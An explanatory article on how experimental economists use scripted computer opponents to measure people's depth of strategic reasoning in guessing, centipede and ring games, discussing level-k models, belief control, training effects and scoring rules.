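# Using computer opponents to measure how deeply people reason in experimental games

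## Why play against other people hides how deeply someone can reason

Depth of strategic reasoning is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that a person takes when choosing in a game. To economists, a game is any situation where each player's earnings depend on both their own choices and those of the other players. Experimental economists study games by bringing people into a laboratory, explaining the rules and paying them according to what they and the others choose. In some of these experiments, a program called a computer opponent, or robot player, replaces one or more of the people. Researchers use computer opponents partly to measure depth of reasoning, which is hard to do when people play only each other.

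### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The difficulty is easiest to see in a game where every player names a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Economists often call it the beauty contest, after a passage where John Maynard Keynes described newspaper readers competing to pick the face closest to their average taste. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the classic experiment with groups of 15 to 18 people. The winner of each round got 20 German marks (about $13), tied winners split the prize, and everybody else got nothing.

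A player's best response is the choice that earns her most, given what she expects the others to do. If she expects them to average 50, she should guess about 33. (Slightly less, in fact, because her own guess counts towards the average: in a group of 15 the exact figure is 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects made this correction, and the usual round numbers ignore it.)

Guessing above 66.7 is a bad choice whatever the other players do, because two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7 even if everyone names 100. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the others do. Guesses above 66.7 are only weakly dominated, because all losers get nothing. A guess of 80 will often earn the same as a guess of 66.7, sometimes less, and never more.

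A player who thinks the others have seen this expects nobody to choose a number above 66.7, so it makes no sense for her to choose one above 44.4. If she thinks the others have worked that out too, her limit drops to 29.6, and each further step of this reasoning lowers it again, to 19.8 and so on. This process is called iterated elimination. It removes dominated strategies, then those that become dominated once the first are gone. In this game it takes infinitely many steps and leaves only zero. Games in which it leaves each player a single choice are called dominance-solvable.

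Zero is also the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* has a short way of seeing why. If everyone guessed three, each player would want to guess two; if everyone guessed two, each would want 1.33; only at zero does nobody want to move. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, Nagel notes, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

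In the first round of Nagel's two-thirds sessions, nobody guessed zero, and the average guess was 36.73. Three decades later, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues had 72 people at the University of Virginia each propose a number to a teammate (*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, 2026). The proposals averaged 36.56, and their spread was statistically indistinguishable from that of Nagel's guesses.

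The usual explanation is the level-k model, which grew out of Nagel's work and that of Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. Level 0 follows a simple non-strategic rule, such as picking a number at random, which gives an average of 50. Each higher level best responds to the level below it, so level 1 guesses 33, level 2 guesses 22, level 3 guesses 15, and level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. Almost half of Nagel's first-round guesses in the two-thirds game were near 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps. *Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2010), which surveys many other games, also puts most people at one to three steps.

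Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players at each level respond to a mixture of players from all the levels below. They found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. With that average, a two-step player in the guessing game expects 40% of the others to pick at random and 60% to guess 33, so she expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27.

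### One guess, several possible players

These levels don't necessarily measure ability, because a guess of 22 can come from a player who can manage only two steps or from one who can manage many more. A player may work out that random guesses average 50 and that the others will therefore say 33, and then get stuck. But a player who can carry on for ten steps, which would take her to 0.9, will also write 22 if she expects the others to say 33, because 0.9 would lose against those guesses.

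The average guess in Nagel's data was 36.73, and two-thirds of that is about 24. Someone with unlimited powers of reasoning and a perfect forecast of the other players' guesses would have chosen that number, and a researcher sorting guesses by level would have put her at level 2.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, supply a notation for the distinction. A player's capacity, c, is the most steps of reasoning she can carry out in a given game. Her realized level, k, is the number of steps her choice shows. Capacity depends on the game alone. The realized level depends on the game and also on whatever she knows about her opponent, because that shapes what she expects the opponent to do. Writing γ for the game and τ for the information about the opponent, the one firm restriction is

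k(γ, τ) ≤ c(γ).

Players with (c, k) equal to (4, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 2) hold the same beliefs and make the same choice, so an experimenter who watches them only against this opponent cannot tell them apart. Choices against other people therefore give only a lower bound on a person's capacity, a point associated with Ohtsubo and Rapoport's *Depth of reasoning in strategic form games* (2006).

Even the lower bound holds only if the choice came from reasoning. Somebody may write 22 because it is her birthday. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) list confusion, imitation and a taste for efficiency among the other reasons for a choice that looks like level-k reasoning. They also point out that different levels can lead to the same choice, although in the guessing game each level has its own number. Their game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which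 two players decide round after round whether to cooperate or defect. One person may plan to defect throughout because she thinks others pick their plans at random, which is a level-1 belief, while another may do so because she thinks others will defect throughout, which is a level-2 belief.

Those numbers depend on the starting point, though. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) argues that the level an experimenter observes depends on what the player believes about level 0, what level she expects of the other players, and how many steps of reasoning she is capable of. Experimenters usually assume the first and want to infer the third, but the second also affects what they observe. The assumption about level 0 can mislead them too. In the Virginia experiment, the people whom Wang and colleagues identified as non-strategic guessed 49.82 on average,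 close to the textbook 50. The other players who mentioned non-strategic play in their messages put it at 57.57 on average. A player who starts from 57.57 guesses 38 after one step and 26 after two.

Agranov and colleagues mention a study by Bühren and Frank in which chess players guessed much as the general population does. This may be because looking ahead in chess doesn't help in this game, or because the players saw where the reasoning led but doubted that the others would follow it. Guesses alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

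Belief, rather than ability, often seems to limit how deeply people reason. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) give the example of two attorneys who have faced each other many times. One may have learned not to count on the other being rational, and planning her case accordingly doesn't mean she lacks the ability to reason further. In the paper's experiment, at least 60% of subjects stopped short of full reasoning about rationality for reasons other than limited ability.

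But people's own ability to reason is also limited. In a two-person version of the guessing game, two-thirds of the average is one-third of the sum, which is always closer to the lower number. The lower guess therefore wins, and zero cannot lose, whatever a player believes about the other. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which most people still chose numbers above zero in the early rounds, which doubts about the opponent cannot explain. This version does not help count a player's steps of reasoning, however, because a player either sees that the lower number wins or does not.

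Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, conclude from their experiments that neither limits on reasoning nor beliefs about opponents explain play by themselves. In their framework, a person who understands five steps will play at level 3 if she expects her opponent to play at level 2. Capacity itself may also vary with the stakes. In the model from their earlier paper, *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014), people behave as if they weighed the mental effort of one more step against its value, which depends on the payoffs. The same person may therefore reason further when more money is at stake. A measured capacity thus applies to a person in a particular game at particular stakes, and it would be rash to treat it as a fixed trait.

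### Motives that look like shallow reasoning

*Measuring the Depth of Iteration in Humans* (Bayer and Renou, 2007) gives a second example, which shows the problem of belief again and adds another problem. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of the money, which ends the game, or pass, which lets the money grow and gives the other player the turn. Whoever moves last should take. The player just before should therefore take first, and the same reasoning applies back to the opening move, so in equilibrium the first player takes immediately. In the version that Bayer and Renou discuss, this earns her 0.40. One could try to count a player's steps of reasoning by when she takes, with one step for taking on the move just before the last and five for taking at the start.

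A first player who passes may still have reasoned through all five steps and bet that the second player had not. If he passes too, she can take 1.60 at the third move. Even if she got nothing whenever he took the money, passing would earn her more on average than taking the money immediately, as long as she thought the chance of his passing was above one in four.

Or she may want the pot to grow for both of them. Bayer and Renou list a dislike of unequal payoffs, a taste for a larger total and kindness among the reasons people depart from equilibrium, and none of these depends on how many steps of reasoning a person can take. The prisoner's dilemma is the extreme case. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other one does, so cooperating is a dominated strategy. A person who cooperates out of fairness may understand this completely, but a researcher who only counts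 steps would put her at zero.

The guessing game gives players less scope to act on fairness, since there is one prize and they share it only if they tie, but more scope for mischief. A player who has given up on winning, or who enjoys upsetting other people's calculations, loses nothing by writing 100. In a group of 15, one person who moves from 33 to 100 raises the average by about 4.5 and the winning number by about 3. Nagel worried that the all-or-nothing prize might encourage unreasonable guesses. She and John Duffy ran the game with the median in place of the average, so that a few wild guesses would hardly matter. First-round guesses did not differ significantly between the two versions, which suggests that the problem is small, at least at the start of play.

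### What an announced computer opponent takes away

A computer opponent whose rule the experimenter announces should deal with both problems. Bayer and Renou told their subjects that the other players were computers that always reasoned correctly. The announcement fixes what subjects expect of their opponents, which is belief control. And because nobody pays the computers, there is no one to be fair to and no one to spite. (Whether people really play a machine without such feelings is a question for experiments.)

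If a subject plays the two-thirds game against fourteen computers instead of other people, and knows that each computer reasons without error and expects every other player, including her, to do the same, her best guess is zero. She can no longer justify 22 by saying that the others will probably choose 33. Bayer and Renou conclude that a wrong answer in such a design must result from a limited ability to take the steps of reasoning. That is a little strong, because she could also make an arithmetic mistake, lose attention, or misunderstand or disbelieve what the experimenter told her about the computers.

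A flawless computer opponent may not reveal a player's capacity, which Georganas and colleagues define as the highest level the player would show against any opponent. In the 2014 model of Alaoui and Penta, a flawless computer would do so, because people play up to their own limit against opponents they consider more sophisticated than themselves. But Georganas and colleagues raise the possibility that a player accepts that some opponents are cleverer than she is, has no idea how they choose, and treats them as if they were level 0. Someone with a capacity of three who thought this way about a perfect computer would guess 33 and look like a level 1 player.

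What the experimenter tells subjects about the program therefore matters a lot. A subject who is told that all the computers will choose zero has nothing left to work out, while one who is told only that the computers are clever must guess what they will do, as she would with human opponents.

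## What the computer is programmed to do and what subjects are told

Experimenters have programmed computer opponents to pick at random, to take an announced action, to repeat choices that people made earlier, and to play the equilibrium. Play against a random or announced choice shows only whether a subject can best respond. Play against an equilibrium opponent can show how far the subject can reason, provided the instructions leave her something to work out.

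### Random draws and announced actions

Agranov and colleagues used random computers in the two-thirds game with 85 undergraduates at New York University. Each student played in her own group with seven computers, and the instructions explained that each computer would pick a number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The prize was $10. The computers average 50, and her own number counts as well, so a guess g that equals two-thirds of the expected average solves

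g = (2/3) × (g + 7 × 50) / 8,

which gives 31.8. A student who forgets that her own number counts will say 33.

People who can take one step of reasoning should make the same choice as people who can take ten, because the computers are programmed to play at level 0 and one step is enough to find the best response. The design can therefore separate people who take no steps from people who can take at least one, but it can't rank the second group by depth of reasoning.

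In the experiment, 49% of the students guessed between 30 and 37, which Agranov and colleagues counted as level 1. More than half of these students wrote exactly 33, and only one wrote 32. The average guess was 34.3, almost the same as the 35.1 in a comparison group of 91 students who played each other. The computers mainly affected the spread of guesses, which had a standard deviation of 14, compared with 21 in the comparison group.

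Agranov and colleagues conclude that the other 51% were not capable of best responding. That seems too strong. The whole experiment took less than ten minutes of a lecture, instructions included, and some of the students may simply not have taken in what the computers would do. (There is a smaller error in the other direction, since a student who picked a number blindly had about an 8% chance of landing between 30 and 37.)

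If the experimenter announces which action the computer will take, the subject doesn't even need to work out an average. Suppose a player can choose Safe, which pays her 8 whatever happens, or Risky, which pays her 10 if the other player picks Right and 3 if he picks Left, and that he always earns more from Right. Against a person, Safe is a reasonable choice if she thinks the chance of his picking Right is below 5 in 7. She may think this even if she knows that Right is better for him, because she may doubt that he knows it. If the other player is a computer and the experimenter has announced that it will pick Right, Risky pays 10 for certain, so choosing Safe is clearly a failure to best respond.

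Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016) told subjects the computer's strategy in games with two players and two actions each, to remove uncertainty about what the other player would do. This design helps show how much of people's caution comes from doubts about others, but it can't measure how deeply subjects reason, because they no longer have to think about the other player's reasoning.

### Replaying what people chose

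A program can also replay choices that people made earlier. As with any computer opponent, nobody else gains or loses from the subject's choices, but she still has to guess how deeply those people reasoned, as she would with live opponents. Replay is therefore a good comparison for a flawless computer, because the two differ mainly in what the subject can expect of her opponent.

Agranov and colleagues had eight economics graduate students with training in such games play the two-thirds game among themselves. A few days later, 99 undergraduates each took the place of one of the eight and played against the numbers the other seven had chosen. The undergraduates guessed 28.6 on average. One in ten guessed below 1, which nobody in the comparison group did.

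The most informative part of the experiment mixed the two kinds of opponent. Fifty-four students at the University of British Columbia each wrote down eight guesses, for groups that ranged from seven random computers and no graduate students to no computers and seven graduate students. About 43% of the students lowered their guesses or kept them the same as graduate students replaced computers. This group's average guess fell from 34.3 against seven computers to 16.2 against seven graduate students. Their guesses against the computers alone would have put them at level 1, but their guesses against the graduate students were close to the level-3 guess of 15.

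Another 44% of the students varied their choices without any pattern and averaged between 42 and 47 whoever they faced, including the random computer and the graduate students. The similar averages make it more plausible that these students weren't reasoning about their opponents at all, but don't show that they couldn't have done so with more time or better instructions.

Experimenters at National Taiwan University compared two kinds of computer opponent. In one condition, subjects faced computers that played the equilibrium. In the other, they faced a program that repeated what other subjects had chosen against those computers, and they knew that their own choices could not affect those people's pay. Subjects showed deeper reasoning against the equilibrium computers. A subject who considered that the replayed choices had been made against such computers might expect unusually deep reasoning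 behind them, which would make the difference between the conditions smaller than it would be with ordinary human play.

### Three ways to describe a rational computer

A computer that plays the equilibrium in a dominance-solvable game takes a fixed action too. An experimenter can tell subjects what that action is, or teach them what an equilibrium is and say that the computer plays it, or describe the reasoning the computer is programmed to follow and leave them to work out the action.

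Telling subjects which action the equilibrium computer player will take prevents misunderstanding, but they then only have to respond to another announced action. Teaching them the equilibrium concept leaves them to work out the computer's action themselves, though their choices then partly reflect how well they learned the lesson. The Taiwanese experimenters instead described the reasoning behind the computer's choice, in three layers.

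One of their games shows how the layers work. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 100, and each earns more the closer she comes to half of the other's number. A player can guess too low, unlike in the two-person game where the lower number always wins. Half of the other's number is at most 50, so every number above 50 is dominated.

According to the first line of the instructions, the computer tries to earn as much as it can. This makes it first-order rational, so it never picks a number above 50. The second line adds that the computer believes every participant is also trying to earn as much as possible. It therefore expects the subject to pick no more than 50 and picks no more than 25 itself, which makes it second-order rational.

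In the third line, which is the hardest to follow, the computer believes that every participant believes that computers try to earn as much as they can. It therefore expects the subject to work out that computers choose 50 or less, and so to choose 25 or less herself. The computer then chooses at most half of 25, rounded up to 13. This makes the computer third-order rational, and a subject who has followed the reasoning should choose 7 or less.

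The program picked 1, the equilibrium. Taken literally, the three lines only limit the computer's choice to 13 or less, and it would take four more of the same kind to lower that limit to 1. Subjects had to see the pattern and continue it. The same three lines were exactly enough for the experiment's other game, in which four players form a ring and the player who needs the longest chain of reasoning has to predict the choice of a third-order rational neighbour.

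### Coaching and confusion

The case for layers is that they tell subjects how sophisticated the computer is without revealing what it will do. If the instructions teach subjects how to solve the game, their choices partly reflect that teaching, and the experimenter overestimates their ability. Layers reduce this risk but don't remove it. Someone who had never thought of eliminating dominated choices may pick up the idea from the second line, because reading it leads her to consider what the computer is programmed to assume about her choices.

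The wording can also make subjects reason less deeply. "The computer believes that every participant believes" is hard to read, and a subject who gets lost in it may reason through fewer steps than she would against an opponent she could picture. Layered instructions could therefore bias measured depth upward or downward, and the bias probably differs from person to person.

The Taiwanese experimenters propose a control in which some subjects would read the description of the robot but then play against people. The experimenter would compare them with subjects who play against people without reading it. If the readers reason more deeply, they have learned something from the description, and if they reason less deeply, the description has confused them.

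This comparison has its own weakness, at least if everyone in the room reads the same description. A subject may then choose a lower number because she thinks the description has made the *others* cleverer, and the computer was supposed to control for such beliefs. The experimenter could avoid this problem by having subjects who read the description play against replayed choices from people who never saw it.

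### How well trained subjects play

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, instead coached some subjects as much as they could, to learn whether people fail to play the equilibrium because they are unable to find it. Eighty-eight untrained subjects played 16 guessing games with each other. Another 148 people, at the University of California, San Diego and the University of York, learned a rule and then played the same games against a computer whose behaviour they knew.

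In these games a player's guess counts only within a range, which starts at 100 or 300 and ends at 500 or 900. She also has a multiplier of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5, called her target, and she earns more the closer she comes to the other player's guess times that target. In one game the subject could guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 1.5, and the computer from 300 to 500 with a target of 0.7. What she should do depends on which computer she faced:

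- A subject trained for level 1 faced a computer that guessed at random. She should expect 400 and guess 600.
- A subject trained for level 2 faced a computer that played level 1. It treated her guess as random, with an average of 500, and so guessed 350. Her best response is 525.
- A subject trained for equilibrium faced a computer that guessed 500, and her best response is 750.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford also trained people to use level 3 reasoning and two elimination rules. One rule removes one round of dominated guesses and the other removes two, and both then treat the other player's remaining guesses as equally likely.

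Subjects were paid for the points they earned against the computer, so a subject made the most money by following her rule. Before the games, she took a test on how to find her rule's guesses. The test paid $5 in San Diego and £2.50 in York, and anyone who failed it had to leave. The working-paper version, *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (2004), gives the results for each rule. A guess counts as exact if it is within half a unit of the right answer, in games where a subject had at least 200 whole numbers to choose from.

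| Rule the subject learned | What the computer did | Subjects who passed the test | Failed the test | Exact guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Guessed at random | 25 | 0% | 80.0% |
| Level 2 | Played level 1 | 27 | 0% | 91.0% |
| Level 3 | Played level 2 | 18 | 0% | 84.4% |
| One round of elimination | Guessed at random among the numbers left after one round | 30 | 3.2% | 62.1% |
| Two rounds of elimination | Guessed at random among the numbers left after two rounds | 19 | 5.0% | 55.6% |
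| Equilibrium | Played the equilibrium | 29 | 19.4% | 70.3% |

The untrained subjects, playing each other, made the exact equilibrium guess 18% of the time. Only a small part of the gap between 18% and 70.3% comes from sending home the people who failed the equilibrium test. The percentages imply that seven people failed. Even if all seven had stayed and got every game wrong, the 70.3% would have fallen only to about 57%.

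Most people can therefore find an equilibrium in these games once someone has shown them how. Costa-Gomes and Crawford take this as a reason to think that untrained subjects miss the equilibrium because of what they believe about others, or because of other factors, "possibly including lack of training". That last qualification matters a great deal for measuring depth, because a person who can follow a method after a lesson might never have thought of it by herself.

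In the slides for a 2009 talk, *Studying Strategic Thinking by Monitoring Search for Hidden Payoff Information*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford point out that an experimenter can't explain to subjects how a robot will determine their pay without teaching them how the robot works, which is already training. The computer therefore removes subjects' uncertainty about their opponent at the same time as the explanation adds to their knowledge. Their closest equivalent to an untrained robot subject is someone in the main experiment who followed one of the rules almost perfectly without being taught it.

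The slides also show how much subjects' results depend on what they are taught. Some equilibrium subjects learned only one of three ways to find the answer. Those who learned to start from any pair of guesses and keep best responding until nothing changed all passed the test, and 86.1% of their guesses were exact. Among those who learned iterated elimination, 27.8% failed, and the rest made 62.5% exact guesses. A third group learned to propose a pair of guesses and check whether either player would want to change their guess. More than half failed, though those who passed did about as well as the best-response group. Each group had only 13 people, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But all the groups faced the same computer in the same games, and an experimenter who looked only at the scores might have concluded that some groups were much better at strategic reasoning than others.

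Elimination seems particularly unnatural. Seven of 19 people who learned the one-round elimination rule passed a test that counted level-2 answers as wrong, then drifted into making level-2 guesses in the games, which cost them money. One of them made the exact level-2 guess in all 16 games. This is a problem for the layered instructions, which describe a computer in terms that lead most directly to elimination, because a subject may well arrive at a low number by some other route.

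The table shows that subjects trained for level 1 made fewer exact guesses than those trained for levels 2 and 3, even though the best response to a random computer is the easiest to compute and nobody failed the test on it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that some of these subjects thought they could outguess the random computer. If so, some of the New York students who missed the range from 30 to 37 may also have known what random numbers average and gambled anyway. The share of people who can't take a single step of reasoning would then be smaller than 51%, but these two experiments can't establish how much smaller.

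### A computer against which every choice is equally good

In some games, a computer that plays the equilibrium is not a useful opponent. When the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose at random with particular probabilities, a subject facing this computer has no reason to think about what to choose.

In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) used a game of this kind called Pursue-Evade. A pursuer and an evader each choose Left or Right. The pursuer takes one token from the evader if both choose Left and two if both choose Right. Otherwise, no tokens change hands. The game is zero-sum, and in equilibrium each player chooses Left two-thirds of the time.

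A pursuer who faces a computer evader playing this way wins one token two-thirds of the time if he chooses Left, and two tokens one-third of the time if he chooses Right. Either choice, or any mixture of the two, earns him two-thirds of a token on average. A pursuer who has solved for the equilibrium therefore earns no more on average than one who always chooses Left.

Thirty students played Pursue-Evade for 200 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the player chose Left at the equilibrium frequency for 6 of the 15 pursuers and 14 of the 15 evaders. Some evaders chose the same side almost every time and lost nothing by doing it, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that evaders reasoned less deeply.

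Shachat and colleagues wanted to know whether people stay at a mixed equilibrium once their opponent is playing it, rather than to measure depth of reasoning, so the subjects' indifference was essential to the test. They also left out belief control on purpose. After subjects had played each other for 23 rounds, a program took over from the opponent without anyone telling them. Shachat and colleagues call this a difficult choice and explain that they wanted subjects to keep thinking about a human opponent, since earlier studies had found that people behave differently when they know they face a machine.

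If the computer departs from the equilibrium mixture, subjects can again earn more by choosing well. If the evader chose Left only half the time, Left would earn the pursuer half a token and Right a whole one. Shachat and colleagues cite several experiments in which people generally exploited computers like this. But such a computer tests whether people notice a frequency and respond to it, which again takes only one step. To measure depth, the experimenter needs a game in which the subject has a single best response to the computer's action and must reason through several steps to work out what that action is. The guessing games above meet both conditions.

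### Quizzes, feedback, order and pay

A comprehension quiz helps to separate people who reason shallowly from people who misunderstood the rules, but it also changes the sample. Costa-Gomes and Crawford lost about 20% of both their trained subjects and their main group of untrained ones, nearly all because of the tests. The people who leave may well be worse at reasoning than those who stay, so a strict quiz gives cleaner data on a more able group, and the results will tend to overstate how well people in general reason.

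Passing a quiz doesn't mean a subject will try, either. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) ran an earlier experiment with 15 trained subjects. According to Agranov and colleagues, these subjects earned money for finding the equilibrium action, whatever their partner did. Three revealed in comments or exit questionnaires that they had not tried to identify equilibria, and the experimenters excluded them from the analysis, though the results for all 15 were similar. Asking subjects afterwards what they were doing is easy and occasionally explains a score completely.

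Feedback is a bigger problem with a computer opponent than with people, because an equilibrium program always makes the same choice in a given game, so a subject who sees the result of one round can copy the answer in the next. Neither Costa-Gomes and Crawford nor the Taiwanese experimenters gave feedback during play. Practice can change people's choices even without feedback, as in one earlier experiment where guesses in the two-thirds game fell over repeated rounds. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked for this by including the same game twice, in third and twelfth place, and found no significant difference between the guesses.

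When the same person faces both a computer and human choices, what she reads about one may affect how she plays the other. The Taiwanese experimenters had 136 subjects face the flawless computers first and 157 face the replayed choices first. This balances the carry-over across the group, but each person still played in only one order. Agranov and colleagues avoided the problem in New York by giving each class only one kind of opponent, so they never saw the same student play against two. In British Columbia, they had students fill in all eight guesses on one sheet, partly to check for carry-over. Those students' guesses against seven computers, and against seven graduate students, did not differ significantly from those of the New York classes.

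Payment has to reward only the best response. Each New York student who faced computers or graduate students played in her own group, so all of these students could win $10 without having to beat their classmates. Costa-Gomes and Crawford drew five of the 16 games at random for each subject and paid for the points earned in those. To avoid mistaking caution for poor reasoning, they also designed the payoffs so that the best response to a random computer is the target times the midpoint of the computer's range, whatever the subject's attitude to risk.

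Even with payoffs like these, total earnings are a bad guide to how well someone reasoned. In San Diego, subjects trained for level 2 earned $62.03 on average and those trained for level 1 earned $45.22, largely because the level 1 group faced a computer that chose at random, whose choices nobody could predict.

Mixing differently trained people in one room accidentally helped expose copying. One level-1 subject's guesses matched those of a neighbour who was playing level 2. Costa-Gomes and Crawford concluded that the level-1 subject had been copying, and they dropped that subject's data.

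## How choices are turned into a level of reasoning

Experimenters need a rule for converting subjects' choices into a number of steps of reasoning. Much of this work uses ring games and guessing games. Two scoring rules are common, and they can assign different levels to the same choice.

### Four players in a ring

In a ring game, each player's earnings depend on her own choice and on one neighbour's. In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) used a ring of four players who each chose a, b or c. Player 1's earnings depended on player 2's choice, player 2's on player 3's, player 3's on player 4's, and player 4's on player 1's.

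Player 4 has a dominant choice, which pays more than the other two whatever player 1 does. A subject in that position needs one step of reasoning and doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. As player 3 she has no dominant choice, so she has to work out what player 4 will do and then find her best response, which takes two steps. As player 2 she has to work out what player 3 will do after player 3 has thought about player 4, which takes three steps. As player 1 she needs four steps.

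Every subject plays all four positions in two games, which makes eight choices. Only player 4's payoffs differ between the games, and this changes his dominant choice from a to c. As a result, the best responses of players 3, 2 and 1 also change.

| Position | Steps needed | Equilibrium choice in game 1 | Equilibrium choice in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | 1 | a | c |
| Player 3 | 2 | a | b |
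| Player 2 | 3 | b | a |
| Player 1 | 4 | a | c |

### Why there are two games

A single game would give misleading results. Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, points out that in game 1 the equilibrium choices of players 1, 2 and 3 are also the rows whose payoffs have the largest sum. Somebody who just picks the row with the largest sum will look like a very deep reasoner. In Kneeland's main group of 80 subjects, 82.5% made the equilibrium choice as player 1 in game 1, but only 41.3% did so in game 2, where adding up rows gives the wrong answer.

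Kneeland therefore looks at both games together. A subject has to make the equilibrium choice in both games in every position that her reasoning can reach. In the positions it can't reach, she should make the same choice in both games. This second condition comes from what Kneeland calls an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a subject who reasons to order k and no further ignores changes in the payoffs of anyone k or more places further round the ring.

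Suppose a subject is rational but doesn't believe that player 4 responds to his own payoffs. When she plays as player 3, she expects the same thing from him in both games, and her own payoffs haven't changed either, so her best choice stays the same. A subject who reasons one step further will change her choice as player 3, but not as player 2 or player 1. The predicted patterns are:

- First order: equilibrium choices as player 4, and the same choice in both games in the other three positions.
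- Second order: equilibrium choices as players 4 and 3, and the same choice in both games as players 2 and 1.
- Third order: equilibrium choices as players 4, 3 and 2, and the same choice in both games as player 1.
- Fourth order or higher: equilibrium choices in all four positions.

Kneeland's subject may believe anything about an irrational player 4, as long as the belief doesn't change with player 4's payoffs. The usual level-k assumption, that level 0 picks at random, is a special case.

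Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order. Subtracting each figure from the one before leaves 7% at order zero, 22% at the first order, 27% at the second, 22% at the third and 22% at the fourth or above, an average of about 2.3. This is deeper than most guessing games suggest. But the subjects were playing other people, so doubts about their opponents could still have kept some of them from reasoning as deeply as they were able to.

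### A player with a lucky number

The exclusion restriction fails if a subject thinks her opponent has some method of choosing that isn't rational but does depend on his payoffs. Friedenberg and Kneeland illustrate this with two players and four choices each. These are one player's payoffs, which are the same in both of their games:

| Opponent's choice | She picks a | She picks b | She picks c | She picks d |
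|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| b | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| d | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The opponent's dominant choice is a in the first game and d in the second. If the player is sure he will make that choice, she should pick b in the first game and earn 16, then pick a in the second and earn 18. If she thinks he ignores his payoffs, she should make the same choice in both games.

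But suppose she thinks there is one chance in five that he looks for a choice that could pay him 6, because 6 is his lucky number. In the first game that choice is c. Choosing b would now earn her 13.2 on average and choosing d would earn 15.2, so she picks d. In the second game his lucky choice is a, and her best choice is still a. She has responded to a change in his payoffs without making the equilibrium choices, and none of Kneeland's patterns fits her. (Friedenberg and Kneeland base their own test of ability on choices like these.)

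She can also make the equilibrium choices without being certain that he is rational. With these payoffs, b is a better choice than d in the first game if she thinks he is more than 90% likely to make the dominant choice. A score of two therefore means that her choices are consistent with a firm belief in his rationality, but her belief may be weaker.

### Rows with a zero in them

Jin tested how much Kneeland's results depend on the particular payoffs, using 192 Berkeley undergraduates and two new pairs of ring games. In the first pair, the equilibrium row never had the largest sum and no row contained a zero. The distribution of orders was statistically indistinguishable from Kneeland's, and over 40% of subjects still reached the third order or higher. So the depth Kneeland found doesn't seem to come from subjects choosing the row with the largest sum.

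In one game of the second pair, the equilibrium choices of players 1, 2 and 3 were the rows with the smallest sums, and each row contained a zero. Only 10.5% of subjects made the equilibrium choice as player 1 in that game, although 99% made the dominant choice as player 4. The share of subjects at the third order or higher fell to about 10%.

It seems unlikely that these students were so much worse at reasoning than those in the next session. Jin found that 17 of them made the equilibrium choice unless its row contained a zero, in which case they chose the row with the largest sum. Some of these 17 made the equilibrium choice in all four positions in the other game of the pair, where they had no zeros to avoid. Avoiding a row with a zero is sensible if you think there is a small chance that your neighbour will make a mistake and leave you with nothing, but the scoring rule counts it as a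 failure to reason.

The experimenters at National Taiwan University swapped two of player 4's rows in Kneeland's game 1 so that the other players' equilibrium choices would no longer be the secure actions, meaning the choices whose worst possible payoff is highest. The swap moved the equilibrium to b for player 1 and c for players 2 and 3. According to Jin, those are the rows in Kneeland's games that have the smallest sums and contain zeros. Subjects could no longer arrive at the equilibrium choice just by picking the secure action. However, those who worked out the equilibrium probably had a new reason to avoid it, at least if they didn't fully trust the description of the computers.

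Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect, and so invalidate, the order of rationality a researcher identifies. They propose axioms that a game should meet, which lead them to a new class of ring games called e-ring games.

### Elimination in a two-person guessing game

The Taiwanese experimenters, Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), give the full payoff rule for their guessing game in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*. Aiming for half of the other player's number was one of three versions. In each, a player picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and earns

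0.2 × (100 − |own guess − p × other's guess|),

where p is 2/3, 1/2 or 1/3. A player loses 0.2 for each unit between her guess and her target, which is p times the other player's guess. Because distance always costs money here, high guesses are strictly dominated, and not just weakly as in the beauty contest.

With p = 2/3, the highest possible target is two-thirds of 100, or 66.7, and the nearest whole number is 67. Any guess above 67 is further from every possible target than 67 is, so it earns less whatever the other player does. The first round of elimination therefore leaves 1 to 67. If a player knows that the other will not go above 67, the highest possible target is 44.7, so the second round lowers the limit to 45. The third round lowers it to 30 and the fourth to 20.

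| Rounds of elimination | Highest remaining guess, p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 11 |
| 3 | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 1 |

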